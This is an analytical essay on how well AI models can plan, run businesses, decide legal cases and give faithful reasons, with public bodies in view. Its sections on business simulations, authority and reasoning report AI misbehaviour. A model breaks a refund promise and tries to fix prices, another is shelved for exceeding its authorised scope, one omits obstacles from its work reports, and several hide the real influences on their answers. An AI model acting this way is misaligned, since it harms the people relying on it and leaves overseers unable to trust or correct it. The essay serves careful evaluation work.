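Computer scientists have tested planning separately from execution for decades. A formal planning problem lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one and what each one changes. In Blocksworld, the classic example, a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. A program can check every step of a plan, so there is no dispute about whether the plan works.

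In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared three models with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on a set of planning problems. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA when the actions and objects had ordinary names. All three models did worse when meaningless strings replaced the names, though the drop was smaller than in older models. The models evidently got some help from the names, which LAMA does not use.

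Few people now deny that language models can plan to some extent. For public work, the harder part is defining the problem. A court can describe its hearing rooms, judges and time limits precisely enough for a scheduling program, and it could check a model's timetable against that description. But a minister who wants to reduce homelessness has no complete list of possible actions and doesn't know exactly what each would change.

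### Real work at AI companies and elsewhere

AI companies have begun to publish results from their in-house use of AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents had a success rate of 79% on monitoring training runs, 35% on launching them, and 25% on writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

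These rates are well below what the time horizons suggest. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope as Opus 4.5 would complete about 82% of three-hour tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary on the OpenAI data and similar data from Google, argues that horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. It calculates that agents complete 80% of tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies.

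Some of the gap comes from how each side measures human time. METR times people who are new to the project, and the commentary notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. At that speed, three hours of an OpenAI researcher's time could equal 30 hours on METR's scale, and the predicted success rate would fall from 82% to about 54%, not far above OpenAI's 46%. This alone can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold differences at the 80% level. The extra difficulty of real work presumably accounts for much of the rest, and it seems to lower the agents' performance most where an employer wants high reliability.

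Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a rubric that applies the same standards as for human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, their successors still fell short of the standard for an employee, as did every other model among the six tested (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

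An average of 65% sounds closer to success than that verdict does, because a rubric gives credit for unfinished work. Tests of computer use have the same problem. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0 would be impressive if it meant that Astra finished about 73 tasks in 100, but if it were an average of partial scores, Astra could in principle have reached it without finishing any. A benefits payment with the right name and amount but the wrong bank account could earn partial credit, even though the money would not reach the claimant.

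Some newer tests are stricter. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments, passes only work that meets every requirement, and work with an invented citation scores zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, but that ratio doesn't show the failure rate, which a court would want to know. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

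The models do best on long projects when the goal is clear and the product can be tested. According to Anthropic's account in the same article, an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days, and the result started up on a laptop.

Agents have done worse at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard to please about their own subject, but METR's November tests had similar findings. Newsroom America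 reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A large part of a minister's or regulator's job is deciding what is worth doing and whether an argument is good.

### Tests closest to public office

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is one of the few tests to include government work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compared a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

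The government occupations in GDPval are compliance officers, administrative services managers, supervisors of police and detectives, social workers and recreation workers. They don't include judges, ministers or benefits officials. The model gets the instructions and files at the start and produces one document. It might write an excellent social worker's report, but the test doesn't include the visit where a child says something that changes the case.

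OpenAI has since built a longer version for its own use, GDPval v2, which draws on consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects will be concentrated in a few of them. Their benchmark deliberately leaves out government. That makes sense for investors who want to follow the frontier of AI, but it leaves public bodies with even less evidence about how well AI can do their work.

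Running a business is a closer parallel to managing an institution, because the manager has to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, 2025) tests this with a simulated business. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and has to order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, while the one person who tried it made $844. But the average doesn't show how badly individual runs went. The model's worst run ended with less than it started with. In one run it treated the business as closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI.

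Later models made more money, but profit can rise while conduct gets worse. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned about $8,000 in a simulated year after being told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and didn't send it, and it tried to fix prices in a version with competing machines. Because the instructions encouraged ruthlessness, the result doesn't show how the model would behave under a public body's code of conduct.

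Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with real money in *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. The model turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Real customers caused problems that might not have come up in a simulation, since Anthropic's staff enjoyed talking the model into bad deals. If a model had a governance role, benefit claimants and company lobbyists would have stronger reasons to manipulate it.

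Newer models did better in the second phase of the project, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic had added a second AI agent as chief executive to restrain the shopkeeper, but the chief executive approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. The shopkeeper also considered a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, until a staff member pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

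A recent trial in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* gave Claude Fable 5.2 an even more open instruction to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the writer's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects are coming up. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The planning is impressive, and a policy unit could use the same skill. But it will take a year to find out whether the plan works, and most policies take longer to judge.

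### Simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated international crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. It could announce one action and take another.

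The models reasoned about deception and reputation in some detail. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever gave way to its opponent, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it knew a deadline was approaching, so testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look like a cautious adviser.

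The 95% figure describes Payne's games, not what would happen if a government consulted these models. Payne wrote the scenarios and the escalation ladder, and a model that treats the exercise as a game has little reason to avoid nuclear war. Real leaders have allies, generals and families, and can ask for more time. The games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. The models Payne tested are also well behind the current frontier.

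Bad behaviour in a simulation is still more informative than good behaviour. If a model escalates whenever it has a deadline, a government knows to check for that specific weakness before letting the model advise anyone. A model that behaves well may have recognised the test. OpenAI found more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary that quotes the company's safety report.

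### Skill and authority

A model that can carry out a long task may still go beyond the limits of the job. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The problem is more serious for a public body, because officials have only the powers that the law gives them. If a tribunal asks an agent to collect the medical evidence for an appeal and the hospital doesn't reply, a persistent agent might access the hospital's records without authority. A more capable agent would find more ways to do this, and a benchmark that scores only the finished file would count it as a success.

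OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the report on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model did about as well on most tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the same commentator complains that the model often does more than the user wanted, though this is one critic's judgement, based mostly on informal evidence. The omissions may matter more to a tribunal, because if the agent can't open one of the medical reports and doesn't mention it, the judge who signs the decision will think the agent considered all the evidence.

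## How models decide legal cases compared with judges

An agent that leaves a medical report out of its summary may mislead the judge, but the judge still makes the decision. Legal scholars have tested how models decide cases themselves by reusing experiments designed for human judges. They give the model much the same file and question as the judges had, then compare the answers. The comparison is hard to interpret because lawyers disagree about whether a judge who always follows the law is a good judge.

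### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, with small changes. The briefs were fictitious and focused on one easily understood point of law. They varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions. Law professors surveyed predicted that precedent would have the stronger effect.

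In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't. The judges had responded more to the defendant's character than to the precedent. Students in the judges' experiment had behaved much like GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal rule alone and gives no weight to sympathy or fairness. They reworded the instructions to try to make it act more like the human judges. The January 2025 version of their paper, *Judge AI*, reports "little success" with this, and the abstract revised that October reports none.

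Posner and Saran count only 31 judges in the comparison, or about eight for each version of the case. Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, so it isn't clear that a good formalist should have followed it as closely as GPT-4o did. Giving a weak precedent too much weight is a legal mistake, even if it looks like following the law.

### A car accident and two states

In the other experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a drier case, a fictitious car accident with links to both Kansas and Nebraska. The main question was which state's law governed the claim. The answer could affect the amount awarded, because a cap on damages might apply.

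Part of the task was deciding which state's law applied. Some judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, which follows *lex loci delicti*, a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in an imaginary court in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In this case, that was the state where both parties lived, not the state where the accident happened. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic.

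The judges followed the law about 77% of the time in Wyoming and less than half the time in South Dakota. Klerman and Spamann still found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions or that rules constrain judges more than standards do.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this problem to GPT-5. The model reached the legally correct result 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Choosing between the two states at random would be right half the time. (If the Wyoming rate was 77%, an overall rate of 52% implies a rate of about 27% for the South Dakota judges, so the two papers may count differently.) Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

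This is an impressive result on a problem that real judges struggle with, but the test probably made the judges look worse than they are. In court, judges have clerks who research such questions, lawyers who point out mistakes, and a higher court that may reverse them. Klerman and Spamann's judges knew that nobody would appeal. The models may also have had an advantage, because both original experiments were public years before Posner and Saran repeated them, and the answers could have been in their training data.

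GPT-5's perfect score also depends on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a loose standard may be using discretion the standard allows. The 100% therefore means that GPT-5 always gave the answer that follows from a straightforward reading of the law.

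### Whether the formalist is the better judge

Posner and Saran don't conclude that the models are better judges. Their main reason is that departing from a rule can be a strength when the rule would produce a bad result. They also argue that few people would appoint students as judges, so GPT-4o's accuracy is little reason to make it a judge if it decides like a student. Posner asked the audience "Would you want law students to be judges?" in his April 2026 Ryerson Lecture at the University of Chicago, which is the subject of University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

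The reason we don't let students judge cases is that they lack experience with witnesses, evidence and procedure, and probably not that they follow precedent too closely. This weakens the argument from students. If a student and a model both apply the law correctly in one appeal, we can infer little about which other weaknesses they share.

The argument from discretion has a problem too, because the two experiments had different results on whether sympathy affects human judges. It affected them in the war-crimes appeal, but Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that it did in the car accident case, which had about twice as many judges. In their summary, posted by Lutzi (2023) in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*, they report some bias towards plaintiffs whichever party was more sympathetic. They also report that judges who should have applied the modern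 standard tended to apply the older *lex loci* rule.

Some of those departures may have been deliberate. A judge who avoids a damage cap might think that an injured person deserves full compensation. But a judge who applies Wyoming's rule in South Dakota has more likely fallen back on what she learned first. An experiment that records only the outcome can't distinguish wisdom from habit, which a defence of human discretion needs to do. A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be the same thing. That may be true of a judge who bends a rule for a good reason, but it seems less plausible for one who applies the wrong state's rule.

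Posner and Saran are right not to name a winner, because their experiments measure how closely decision-makers follow the law, while the dispute is about how closely they should. The answer depends on the role. An official who checks whether an applicant's income is under a limit should be a formalist. A tribunal that decides whether an appellant had a "good reason" for missing a deadline has to consider fairness, because the law itself requires it.

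In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post based on the first paper, Posner and Saran recommend that AI support human judges rather than fully replicate them. The recommendation is sensible, but it depends on their view of what judging is for. Someone who thinks judges should simply apply the law could recommend the opposite from the same data.

### Law or justice, as instructed

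Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how models and people decide cases where rules conflict with fairness. They ran six experiments using vignettes (short case descriptions) and collected about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

People balanced law against justice, but the models didn't. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, although both affected people. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they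 remained far more rigid than people.

This partly conflicts with *Judge AI*, where precedent strongly affected GPT-4o. The difference may be because precedent was the main legal guide in the war-crimes appeal, whereas it adds little to a vignette that already states a rule. The findings on instructions are easier to reconcile. Posner and Saran's instructions failed to make GPT-4o act like the judges, and Katz and Zamir's produced only a partial shift.

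The study's size is slightly misleading. Fifty thousand decisions can show very precisely how three models respond to six kinds of case, but not how they would respond to other kinds. When a model repeats its answers, each further run also adds less information than a new human participant would. All three models are now well behind the frontier.

Still, if a court used a model that follows whichever of the two it is told to follow, whoever writes the instructions would decide how strict the court is. A legislature normally makes that choice in a statute, and judges adjust it in individual cases. With a model, an administrator or a supplier could change it for every pending appeal by editing one sentence, and the parties might never know.

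A tribunal could try to instruct the model to balance the two, and newer models may do this better, but the tribunal would then have to check whether the balance resembled that of its judges. Katz and Zamir offer their study as a method for questions like this, where nobody can show that a single answer is correct. They compare how much the model's decisions change when the equities change with how much people's decisions do.

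They also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. This is attractive because asylum and sentencing decisions depend so much on the judge. But Katz and Zamir discuss drawbacks of consistency as well as its benefits. When judges disagree about a new kind of case, a higher court can see from their conflicting decisions that the law needs settling. If a single model decided every case the same way, the higher court would lose that signal.

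### The Polish exam

In vignette studies, models usually only have to reach a decision, whereas a judge must also write one that withstands scrutiny. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts, tests this skill in its recruitment exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 exam. Poland's Public Procurement Office started the project to learn how far AI could support the Chamber's work.

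The Chamber was recruiting for 13 places. Candidates need a law degree, a professional legal qualification and at least five years' experience in procurement and civil law. They take a knowledge test of 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to write a judgment from a set of facts. The last stage is an interview, which the models didn't take.

The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. They took the exam after the human candidates, with the same questions and time limits. The research team didn't see the questions in advance. Each model's answers came from a single run. The official examiners marked the written judgments by the usual criteria.

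The models had access to a database of statutes, commentary and past rulings, while the human candidates relied on memory. Software searched the database for passages that seemed relevant and gave them to the model, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | 74% | 40% | 70% |
| Written judgment, marked by the examiners | 37/100 | 30/100 | 8/100 |
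| Written judgment, marked by GPT-4o | 88/100 | 90/100 | 85/100 |

Claude scored 40% on the knowledge test partly because it ran out of time. The search software called the model many times for each question, and Anthropic's usage limits left time for only 30 answers, of which 20 were correct. A court would care about a failure to answer in time as much as about a wrong answer. The examiners had expected more than 90% from anything with access to the legislation, and speculated that a person with the same access would have scored perfectly.

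The search software didn't always help. The team chose its most elaborate version because GPT-4.1 had scored 88.4% with it on 249 questions from earlier years. On the new exam, GPT-4.1 scored 74% with that version and 72% without search. A simpler search, which the team tried afterwards, reached 84%, but it used the multiple-choice options as search terms, which a judge with a real question wouldn't have.

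### Why the written judgments failed

The written paper has a pass mark of 50, but a judgment with a fundamental error fails whatever its total. In the case, a public buyer had rejected a bid because one of the bidder's documents was incomplete. According to the model answer, the buyer should have asked the bidder to complete the document, so the appeal should succeed. Candidates also had to notice smaller points, such as a deadline that fell on a Saturday and so moved to Monday, and an appeal fee that was 5,000 złoty too high.

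All three models scored 0 out of 30 for using legal provisions. They cited articles that didn't exist or didn't apply, and connected past rulings only loosely to the facts. GPT-4.1 scored 18 out of 20 for how it constructed its judgment but 5 out of 30 for analysing the facts. The examiners said it had invented a problem that wasn't in the case. It fell 13 marks short of 50, and its fundamental errors would have disqualified it anyway.

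Claude's judgment is in some ways more worrying because it reached a largely correct result through contradictory reasoning and misapplied law. A test that counted only outcomes would have scored it as a success. But the losing buyer would have received a judgment that didn't explain why it had lost, and an appeal court would have had good grounds to send the case back. Karp and colleagues note that the exam deliberately gives the outcome much less weight than the application of the law.

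The examiners knew that machines had written the judgments, because exam secrecy rules prevented a blind comparison. They argued that this made no difference because the texts were so much worse than the human ones. That is plausible for Bielik, whose judgment received 8 marks, but somewhat less so for GPT-4.1, whose judgment the examiners at first thought was sound.

The evidence from Karp and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that language models are "fundamentally incapable of replacing a human judge". Three models each attempted the same written case once, using software the team built with help from a single legal practitioner. The team suspects that the past rulings it supplied confused the models. The models date from around spring 2025, and GPT-5's later success on the choice-of-law problem is a reason to expect newer models to do better.

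Newer models still struggle with some kinds of legal precision. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tests models on the rules of the Bluebook, the long manual for citations in American legal writing. Among 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and Claude Opus 5 scored 56% on basic case citations. The six models averaged 7% on citations to statutes in electronic sources. Formatting errors are minor compared with invented citations, but these results suggest that a model can apply one clear legal rule perfectly and still make mistakes when it has to follow a manual with hundreds of rules.

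The models did much better at checking formalities. On 101 prepared cases, GPT-4.1 extracted or worked out nine details, such as filing dates, the fee due and the start of the time limit, with 98.1% average accuracy. If its errors were independent, it would get all nine right in about 84% of files, so someone would still have to check its work. Late appeals made up about 4% of the data, so a program that called every appeal timely would have been right about 96% of the time.

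### A lenient marker

The last row of the table comes from a second experiment. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the three judgments as a senior judge would. Using one model to score the output of another is called *LLM-as-a-judge*. Many AI tests rely on it because expert markers are slow and expensive.

GPT-4o passed all three judgments easily. It gave each one 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, although the examiners had given each zero. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 29 marks in the examiners' grading but only 5 in GPT-4o's, which scored Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's. GPT-4o's marks broadly matched the examiners' only for style and language, which carry ten marks.

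GPT-4o was already an old model, and a stronger one might have noticed the missing articles. Even so, a tribunal shouldn't let one model grade another until it has compared the first model's grades with its own judges' grades. If Poland's procurement office had relied on GPT-4o's grades, it would have concluded that all three systems were ready to write judgments.

### What a model favours

A model that ignores sympathy may still be biased in other ways. Karp and colleagues cite research in which models used as graders favoured long answers, were influenced by the order of the options, and preferred text that a model had written. In court, a preference for length could benefit whichever party can afford the longer brief, and a preference for model-written text could put people who write their own appeals at a disadvantage if their opponents use AI.

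In the experiments, GPT-4o's decisions did not depend on how sympathetic one war-crimes defendant seemed, but that doesn't show how a model would treat thousands of benefit claimants who differ in sex, nationality, age and fluency. Those differences can affect a decision through details that look neutral, such as an address or a gap in work history. To detect this, a tribunal would need to change one such detail at a time in its own case files and see whether the model's decisions change.

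A model might also favour a legal philosophy. Contract lawyers have long argued about whether it is acceptable to break a contract and pay damages when that costs less than performing it. Some consider this efficient, while others object that it breaks a promise. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, suggests that choosing a model can amount to making a legal judgment.

Rizner is a product manager at Filevine, a legal software company, and he co-wrote the study he cites, a Filevine working paper, so independent evidence would help. If models do differ in this way when they decide cases, a court that switched AI suppliers could change its contract law without anyone having argued for the change.

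The low noise that Katz and Zamir found would make this more serious, because a single model would apply one view of contract to everyone.

### Cases without a tidy file

In all these experiments, somebody had prepared the facts. The war-crimes briefs dealt with one issue. Karp and colleagues point out that exam cases describe precisely what happened and often leave out irrelevant material, while in a real case the same information has to come from a pile of documents. When the Polish exam paper didn't specify whether a bidder had met a formal requirement, the team's software assumed that it had. That assumption is reasonable in an exam, but an official who made it with real files would approve appeals that the law requires her to reject.

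Gathering evidence is a large part of a tribunal's work. In a disability appeal, the judge may notice that nobody has asked the appellant about his bad days, or that the medical report describes a twelve-minute examination. She can ask another question or request another report. A model given a finished vignette never has to identify missing evidence. The Polish software had a category for allegations it could not decide on the facts given. Such a result would normally lead to a request for more evidence, but the exam provided no way to make one.

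The experiments hardly test judgments of witness credibility either. The car accident case and the war-crimes appeal depended on points of law, so the participants had no witnesses to question. GPT-5 might apply a legal rule correctly and still reach the wrong result because it relied on the wrong witness's account.

Unsettled law poses a different problem, because there is no agreed answer to score models or judges against. Some judges already consult models about the meaning of words. In his lecture, Posner described a federal appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the reply helpful, although the case was decided on other grounds.

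*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects to this practice on principle. It argues that anyone can put words on a page, and that supporters of the method have no plausible account of what makes those words a legitimate legal interpretation. Better models wouldn't resolve this objection, since it would apply even if the model's reading were the one most lawyers preferred. The objection is much stronger when the model's reading settles the case than when a judge uses the reply as she would use a dictionary and then gives her own reasons.

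Posner listed three obstacles to replacing judges with AI. First, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Second, courts form a hierarchy, respond to one another and face political and social pressure, which would be difficult to reproduce artificially. The third, which he called the "paradox of the official story", is that models learn how judges justify decisions but not how they make them. Models learn from judicial opinions, which present decisions as the product of formal reasoning, but judges' real motives are often different and seldom appear in print.

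The paradox is a good explanation for the formalism in the experiments, although nobody has tested it. Whether it is also an obstacle depends on why judges conceal their real motives. If they couldn't defend those motives in public, a system that acted only on the public reasons might be an improvement. But if judges conceal them because good judgment is hard to put into words, the system would lack something important. Probably both happen, and nobody knows in what proportion.

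Posner expects judges to use AI increasingly behind the scenes, sometimes without saying so. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". No experiment could show that a human would decide such a case more accurately. His preference is about who has to answer for a decision that the law doesn't settle, so it would still hold even if a model answered every settled question correctly.

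## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

Posner's first doubt about AI judges was that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. This wouldn't matter with a calculator, because anyone who doubts the answer can redo the sum. But a claimant who loses a disability appeal can't rerun the decision. She has to challenge the grounds for it, for instance by getting a second medical report if the tribunal relied on a mistaken one. The legal duty to give reasons exists partly to let her do this. If the real ground was her nationality, the new report won't help, and she won't know what to complain about.

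A model's stated reasons are *faithful* if they produced its answer, even if they are bad reasons. A model can also give excellent reasons that had no part in its decision.

### Deciding the same file twice

Nobody can tell from a refusal letter alone what caused the refusal. Researchers therefore test a model's stated reasons by running it twice, once on the original input and once with a planted hint or a changed fact. If the answer changes, they check whether the stated reasons mention the hint or the changed fact.

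Suppose a benefits office wants to know whether a model takes account of where claimants were born, which is irrelevant under the scheme's rules. The office makes two copies of 1,000 old files. The copies differ only in the claimant's birthplace, which is a nearby town in one and a town abroad in the other. The model decides all 2,000, with these invented results:

| | Award if born abroad | Refusal if born abroad |
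|---|---|---|
| **Award if born nearby** | 600 | 45 |
| **Refusal if born nearby** | 15 | 340 |

In 940 pairs the decision stayed the same, so those pairs give no evidence that birthplace mattered. In 45 of the other 60, the claimant won only when born nearby, and in 15, only when born abroad. If birthplace had no systematic effect, the split would be about 30 to 30, and one this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tests. Overall, claimants win 64.5% of the time if born nearby and 61.5% if born abroad.

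The office then reads the reasons in those 60 pairs and finds that the model mentioned birthplace in only six. In one of the other pairs, for example, it wrote in one copy that the claimant's account was broadly consistent with the medical report, and in the other that the inconsistencies were too serious. Either letter would look reasonable on its own. But the test can't identify which claimants lost because of their birthplace, since almost any small change to a file may reverse a few borderline decisions.

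*Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes the reverse test, which is to change the factors presented as decisive in a chain of thought and check whether the decision changes. If the model refused a claim and gave as its reason that the claimant walked 200 metres, the office could change the distance to 20. A second refusal would suggest that the distance wasn't decisive, unless the file contained another good ground for refusing.

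Neither version catches every kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026) distinguish three kinds in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need to write a chain of thought to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Planted hints mainly detect the first kind, and researchers look for the other two by altering or rewording the chain of thought. No leading developer publishes results from a full set of these tests.

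### From exam questions to loan applications

Anthropic published the best-known early results in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation was no more trustworthy than a short one.

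Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and changed their line of argument to support it. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. His 498 questions came from standard academic tests, and each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models changed their answer to match the hint in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged a supposed leak of the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a professor's opinion only 53.9%. The second figure is more worrying for a tribunal. A consultant's letter is legitimate evidence, but if the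 decision depended on it, the losing side needs to know so that they can challenge the consultant.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. In his main method, Young asked another model whether the answer depended on the hint. When he instead counted any mention that matched a list of phrases, the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in his study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. The results are good evidence that models omit influences on their answers, but a buyer can't reliably compare rates from different studies.

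Young also searched for keywords in the chains of thought and the final answers separately. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that he asked for one option from a list, which called for little explanation. Whatever the cause, a claimant normally receives the final answer and not the chain of thought.

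Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested decisions much closer to a benefits office's. They had seven models screen job candidates, loan applications and university applicants, and changed one attribute at a time. When loan applications differed only in an added sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

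If the same effect appeared in 10,000 benefit claims, it would change the outcome of about 370, and nobody would notice by reading individual letters. Arcuschin and colleagues used synthetic loan applications, so the size and direction of the effect could be quite different in a benefits office. They warn that changing one attribute can also change others, and they discarded 42% of their candidate attributes for reasons like this. Their method also finds only biases that a person or model has proposed for testing.

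One of the seven, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the others. This made some of its biases visible in the text, so its decisions were easier to check but not necessarily fairer. Asking a model about its principles is even less informative. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) tested older models on simulated immigration decisions. The models' stated principle was that gender should not matter, but their choices slightly favoured women.

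### Astra's shorter chains of thought

Developers care about a related property called *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can work out what a model did, or what influenced it, from its chain of thought. An incomplete chain of thought can still give an observer enough information to do this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra did a task and a second model answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had changed the answer. The second model saw only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and final output, or everything. With only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and left out evidence. Some were empty or nearly empty. An office that kept the chain of thought as its record of why a claim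 failed might find almost nothing in it.

In several tests the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in a test that added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, yet the rationale in its chain of thought looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. Young found the reverse, so a public body can't assume that a model's chain of thought always reveals more than its final answer.

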